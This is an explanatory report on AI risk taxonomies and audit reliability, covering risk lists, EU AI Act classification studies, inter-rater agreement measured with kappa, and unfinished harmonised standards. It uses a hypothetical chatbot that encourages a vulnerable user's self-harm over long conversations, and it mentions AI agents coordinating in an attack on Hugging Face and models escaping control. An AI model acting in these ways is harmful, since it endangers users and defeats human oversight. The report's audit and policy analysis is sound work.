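Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built one of the largest lists. The March 2026 version of their repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They searched the research literature, took suggestions from experts and copied out each risk. They then tried to sort the risks with an existing taxonomy and revised it until the risks fit. The result has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. Many of the 1,725 entries overlap because different frameworks often list the same risk.

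The collected frameworks covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and the narrowest covered one. An auditor who picked a framework at random would probably miss most of the subdomains.

AIR 2024, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, draws its risk categories from policies rather than research. It sorts the risks found in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and in 16 company policies, into 314 detailed categories. The list is useful for comparing what companies and governments prohibit, but it can miss a danger that nobody has written a rule about.

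Three shorter lists have narrower purposes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk to limit what developers and auditors have to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories as the scope of a frontier audit.

| List | Contents | Origin | Where the suicide case goes |
|---|---|---|---|
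| AI Risk Repository | 1,725 risks in 24 subdomains | Research frameworks | Toxic content, unsafe reliance, or both |
| AIR 2024 | 314 categories | Government and company policies | Self-harm |
| EU code of practice | Four named systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Independent experts, after public consultation | Probably none of the four |
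| FRONTIER Act | One definition, covering three kinds of conduct | A bill in Congress | Outside the definition |
| Brundage and colleagues | Four categories | Proposal by researchers | Social effects, though unintended behaviour also fits |

### Where the suicide case drops out

The case fits two of the repository's subdomains. "Exposure to toxic content" includes content that encourages harmful acts, and "overreliance and unsafe use" includes emotional dependence. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to more than one domain, which is sensible in a reference work. But a regulator adding up audit findings might count the case twice, or conclude that one company had a content problem and another had a dependence problem when the same thing had happened at both.

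The choice of category also affects the test. An auditor looking for toxic content might send the chatbot 1,000 dangerous messages and check each reply. An auditor looking for dependence would need to study long conversations, because dependence develops over time. Halden's chatbot might answer all 1,000 messages safely but stop responding safely after three weeks of talking to the same person, and only the second auditor would be likely to notice.

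Brundage and colleagues give "facilitation of self-harm" as an example of a social effect, but their category for unintended behaviour includes errors that harm the user. Two auditors following their scheme could therefore also put the case in different categories.

The EU code's closest category is harmful manipulation, which concerns attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it doesn't cover a case involving one vulnerable user. Developers following the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, so the case could still be covered if Halden looked for the same pattern and found it among thousands of users.

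The U.S. House of Representatives text, the FRONTIER Act, excludes the case more firmly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If 60 users died after 60 separate conversations, the deaths would probably count as 60 incidents, each below the threshold. The model must also have helped with a weapon, escaped control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a listed crime such as murder. Encouraging suicide does not clearly fit any of these.

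This is a reasonable boundary for a law about catastrophes, but a parent worried about this danger would learn nothing about it from a favourable audit under the FRONTIER Act. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots addresses the danger more directly by requiring operators to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. An auditor can check for that protocol without first classifying the harm in a taxonomy.

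### Sorting systems under the EU's AI Act

A list also has to be clear enough that different people use it the same way. The best-studied example is the EU's set of risk classes. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, appliedAI (2023), a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems under the drafts of the Act. It asked whether each product counted as AI, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

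| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. If a law required a 400-hour audit of every high-risk system, 10,000 systems with this mix would need between 480 and about 1,550 auditors. Unclear classes thus also make it hard to plan how many auditors to train.

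Tools for managing staff were mostly easy to classify. The team called nine out of ten high-risk and one unclear, whereas seven out of ten accounting and finance tools were unclear. One difficult case was a system that used cameras on bridges to look for damage on passing trains. The team could not tell whether the system was a "safety component", because the cameras are not part of the train but somebody could get hurt if they miss a fault. In other cases, the team had too little information about the product.

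The study is a useful stress test of the drafts, but appliedAI works with companies that wanted clearer rules, and most of the systems came from ordinary office functions. The study also measured only whether one team could reach an answer, so it doesn't show whether two teams would reach the same one.

Some of the rules have become clearer since then. The Commission issued guidelines on what counts as an AI system in February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of a safety component. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) describes the Commission's draft guidance on the high-risk class, which includes examples from many industries and was open for comment until 23 June 2026. But the final Act also added an exemption for minor or preparatory tasks, which requires a new judgement. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*,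 which contains the systems from the 2023 study, does not account for that exemption.

appliedAI Institute's follow-up study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the Act as adopted to classify products from 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on the products' risk class, and two people checked the results. Of the start-ups, 69 (11%) could not be classified. Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk product. The Commission had predicted in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

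The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% is encouraging, but it does not prove that the law became much clearer. The studies covered different products, and the reviewers in the later one settled disagreements by choosing the "most reasonable" class. Those reviewers also ignored the exemption and finished before the Commission published its draft guidance.

Examples and definitions seem to help. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify their own AI systems with an online tool, then had another 67 do it alone. People struggled with terms such as "safety component", partly because other EU laws define that term differently. They opened definitions and examples more often than other kinds of help. Even so, 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and several blamed the one about whether a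 product law required an outside assessment. Each person classified a different system, so the study can't show how often people agree on how to classify the same one.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Suppose two auditors each classify the same 100 systems. Each calls 30 of them high-risk, and they agree on 80.

| | Second auditor: high-risk | Second auditor: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor: high-risk | 20 | 10 |
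| First auditor: not high-risk | 10 | 60 |

Much of the 80% agreement could be due to chance. If each auditor had labeled 30% of the systems "high-risk" at random, both would have chosen "high-risk" for 9% of systems (0.3 × 0.3) and "not high-risk" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on 58%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people improve on chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

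In this example, *κ* is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers often call anything above about 0.6 "substantial", though this is only a convention. A kappa of 0.52 should worry a regulator because the auditors agreed on only half of the 40 systems in the table that at least one of them called high-risk.

Kappa matters most when dangerous systems are rare. If each auditor called only five of the 100 systems high-risk, they could agree on 90 systems without agreeing on any that were high-risk. Kappa would then be slightly below zero.

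But a low kappa doesn't always mean people disagree much. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to rate 37 requirements that a software tool had written. Pairs of experts broadly agreed 91% of the time about whether each requirement was correct, yet a statistic similar to kappa was −0.13. Nearly every score was high, so there was little variation for the experts to agree about. A regulator should therefore publish the raw counts as well as kappa.

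The same five experts classified two systems under the EU's AI Act. They all called a tool that ranks job applicants high-risk. For software that analyses medical scans, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had picked the second system because its classification was debatable. The experts were not lawyers, and they saw a software tool's classification before giving their own, which may have increased their agreement.

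*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, though of a different task. Four people sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems by whether they concerned AI-specific risks, company procedures or documents. Their overall agreement was 0.69 on a version of kappa for several raters. Agreement was highest for documents, at 0.73, and lowest for AI-specific risks, at 0.61, where one pair of raters scored only 0.46.

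All four raters worked for the same company and had practised together, so auditors from different firms, with different training, might well agree less. The result also suggests that people agree more easily on whether a company has a document than on whether the document deals with a real risk, which may be one reason so many audits concentrate on paperwork.

In the later appliedAI study, the five models' combined vote matched the final label for 89.6% of the classified start-ups, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.84. But the reviewers were checking the models' answers, so they may have accepted some that they would not have reached alone. When they changed an answer, they usually moved a start-up from high-risk to low-risk. The models alone would have put 35% of the start-ups in the high-risk class, while the final labels put 25% there.

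None of these studies asked independent audit firms to classify the same large set of systems. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside their team has formally tested whether people can use their taxonomy consistently. A government should run that test before basing legal duties on the taxonomy.

### The case for starting with a short list

Governments probably don't need to finish a large taxonomy before they require any audits. People can classify risks consistently using a short list if they first train on real cases. For *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2023), two researchers separately sorted 65 incidents into 12 kinds of privacy risk, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.94. They had first worked through 132 other incidents to learn the categories and refine the definitions. Privacy is only one part of AI risk, but a regulator could use the same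 method for other parts.

Starting without a list does cause trouble. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used an AI model to label 96 passages about AI risks from companies' annual reports, without giving it a set of labels to choose from. The model produced 107 labels, many of them different names for the same thing. The researchers merged these into eight themes, all of which fitted within their existing list of ten categories. The ten categories were therefore enough for these passages, though companies write annual reports largely for investors. The eight themes included reputational harm and strategic competition, but none obviously covered risks to a suicidal user.

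Audits can also test a company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues define frontier auditing partly as checking what developers say about their safety and security. If Halden claims that its chatbot offers a crisis helpline in 99% of conversations about suicide, Larkfield can hold 2,000 such conversations and count how often it does, without assigning the result to a risk category. This kind of audit is a good way to catch false statements, but it is a poor way to compare companies because each company chooses what to claim. Halden might say nothing about long conversations, and a rival might publish a different measure.

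Categories also improve when people use them. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a taxonomy of AI security incidents that researchers tried on 16 cases and revised before three people labelled five more. Their labels overlapped by an average of 71%. Five cases are too few to prove much, but the exercise showed that the researchers had no standard way to judge how far an incident would apply to other systems. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues similarly rewrote their instructions after practising on 21 requirements, and repeated this until the raters agreed well enough to continue.

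Large collections of incidents can show which categories people need. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) sorts 1,331 incidents involving children and AI. Five of its categories, including misinformation and intellectual property, together contain only 31 incidents. A regulator might merge these small categories in a list for children's products. But it should not merge categories of catastrophic risk because they contain few incidents, since these risks may matter a great deal even if nothing has happened yet.

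Another problem with waiting for a complete list is that new risks keep appearing. Slattery and colleagues found risks from interacting AI agents in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. An auditor who strictly followed one of the other frameworks might not look for agents coordinating as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

As a sensible compromise, a regulator could publish perhaps a dozen broad categories, with definitions, borderline examples and a place for anything that doesn't fit. It could then ask ten auditors to sort the same 50 cases. At 15 minutes a case, this would take 125 hours in total, far less than one audit of a frontier developer. The regulator could publish the results, rewrite the categories that caused the most disagreement and repeat the exercise the next year. Until auditors agree reasonably well, they should state in each report which list they used and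 what it leaves out, and nobody should use the reports to rank companies.

### Names, severity and acceptable levels

Two auditors can agree on what to call a risk and still disagree about how serious it is, and a better taxonomy would not settle that disagreement. Suppose Larkfield and a rival both find that Halden's chatbot encourages self-harm in three out of every 100,000 conversations about suicide. Larkfield calls the problem minor because the rate is low, but the rival calls it severe because Halden has ten million such conversations a month, which means 300 dangerous ones.

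There is some evidence of this kind of disagreement among security specialists. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, ranks the risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking with one based on reported incidents. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads, ranked first among the experts but twelfth by incidents. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts but second by incidents.

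The two rankings used the same names for risks but put them in different orders of priority. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, was only 0.20. The comparison covered just 17 risks, and the uncertainty range ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement might be no better than chance or might be moderate. It is also unclear which ranking is better, because experts may exaggerate a fashionable danger and incident reports may miss attacks that nobody noticed.

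Slattery and colleagues left likelihood and severity out of their repository, though they consider both important for future work. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes severity, through thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. These thresholds make the boundary clearer, but an auditor still has to estimate whether an event that has never happened could kill 40 people or 60.

Even auditors who agree on severity may disagree on how much risk is acceptable. Halden's chatbot might persuade thousands of users to seek help and encourage 300 others to harm themselves. Some people would accept that harm if the number helped were large enough, and others would insist on fixing the fault first. The FRONTIER Act would leave the same kind of judgement about catastrophic risks to assessors who each propose their own methods. Government minimum requirements might bring their answers closer together, but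 the bill itself does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

The EU has made some of these decisions in advance by listing high-risk uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this as an abstract assessment by lawmakers and the Commission, and notes that companies must still judge the risks of their own systems. For example, the vendor of a listed hiring tool must manage the risk of unfair rejection, but the list doesn't specify what difference between men's and women's scores would be too large.

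### Europe's unfinished standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in much of this detail. A company that follows one can presume it meets the parts of the AI Act the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

In May 2026, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues described the standards as unfinished and at risk of further delay. By October, only the standard on quality management was available. An auditor could use it to check how the hiring tool's vendor organises its work, but the vendor still had no harmonised standard for how accurate the tool must be or how it should perform on unusual applications.

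The Act does not provide a list of risks to use in the meantime. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues found that only 27 of the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems (31%) directly address AI-specific risks. Most of the rest concern procedures and documents. All 18 requirements in the article on risk management are procedural, because the Act leaves each company to identify the foreseeable risks of its own product.

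Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues therefore made their own list. They collected the raters' descriptions of the risks behind each requirement, merged those that meant the same thing, and were left with 40 sources of risk. These include unrepresentative data, people trusting a system too readily, and attackers tampering with a model. The list does not explicitly include the risk that a system's users come to differ from the people in its training data, although other taxonomies usually do. The researchers call the list a minimum, since companies must also look for risks not mentioned in the Act.

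This flexibility is useful for unusual products, but it leaves auditors without a shared list of risks. Two vendors could sell nearly identical hiring tools and list different risks. One might include the risk that the tool cuts off the last pages of long applications, and the other might not think of it. An auditor who only checked that each vendor had followed its own list could pass both. A harmonised standard on risk management could prevent this by requiring every provider of a hiring tool to consider the same core risks and to test how its product handles a four-page application.
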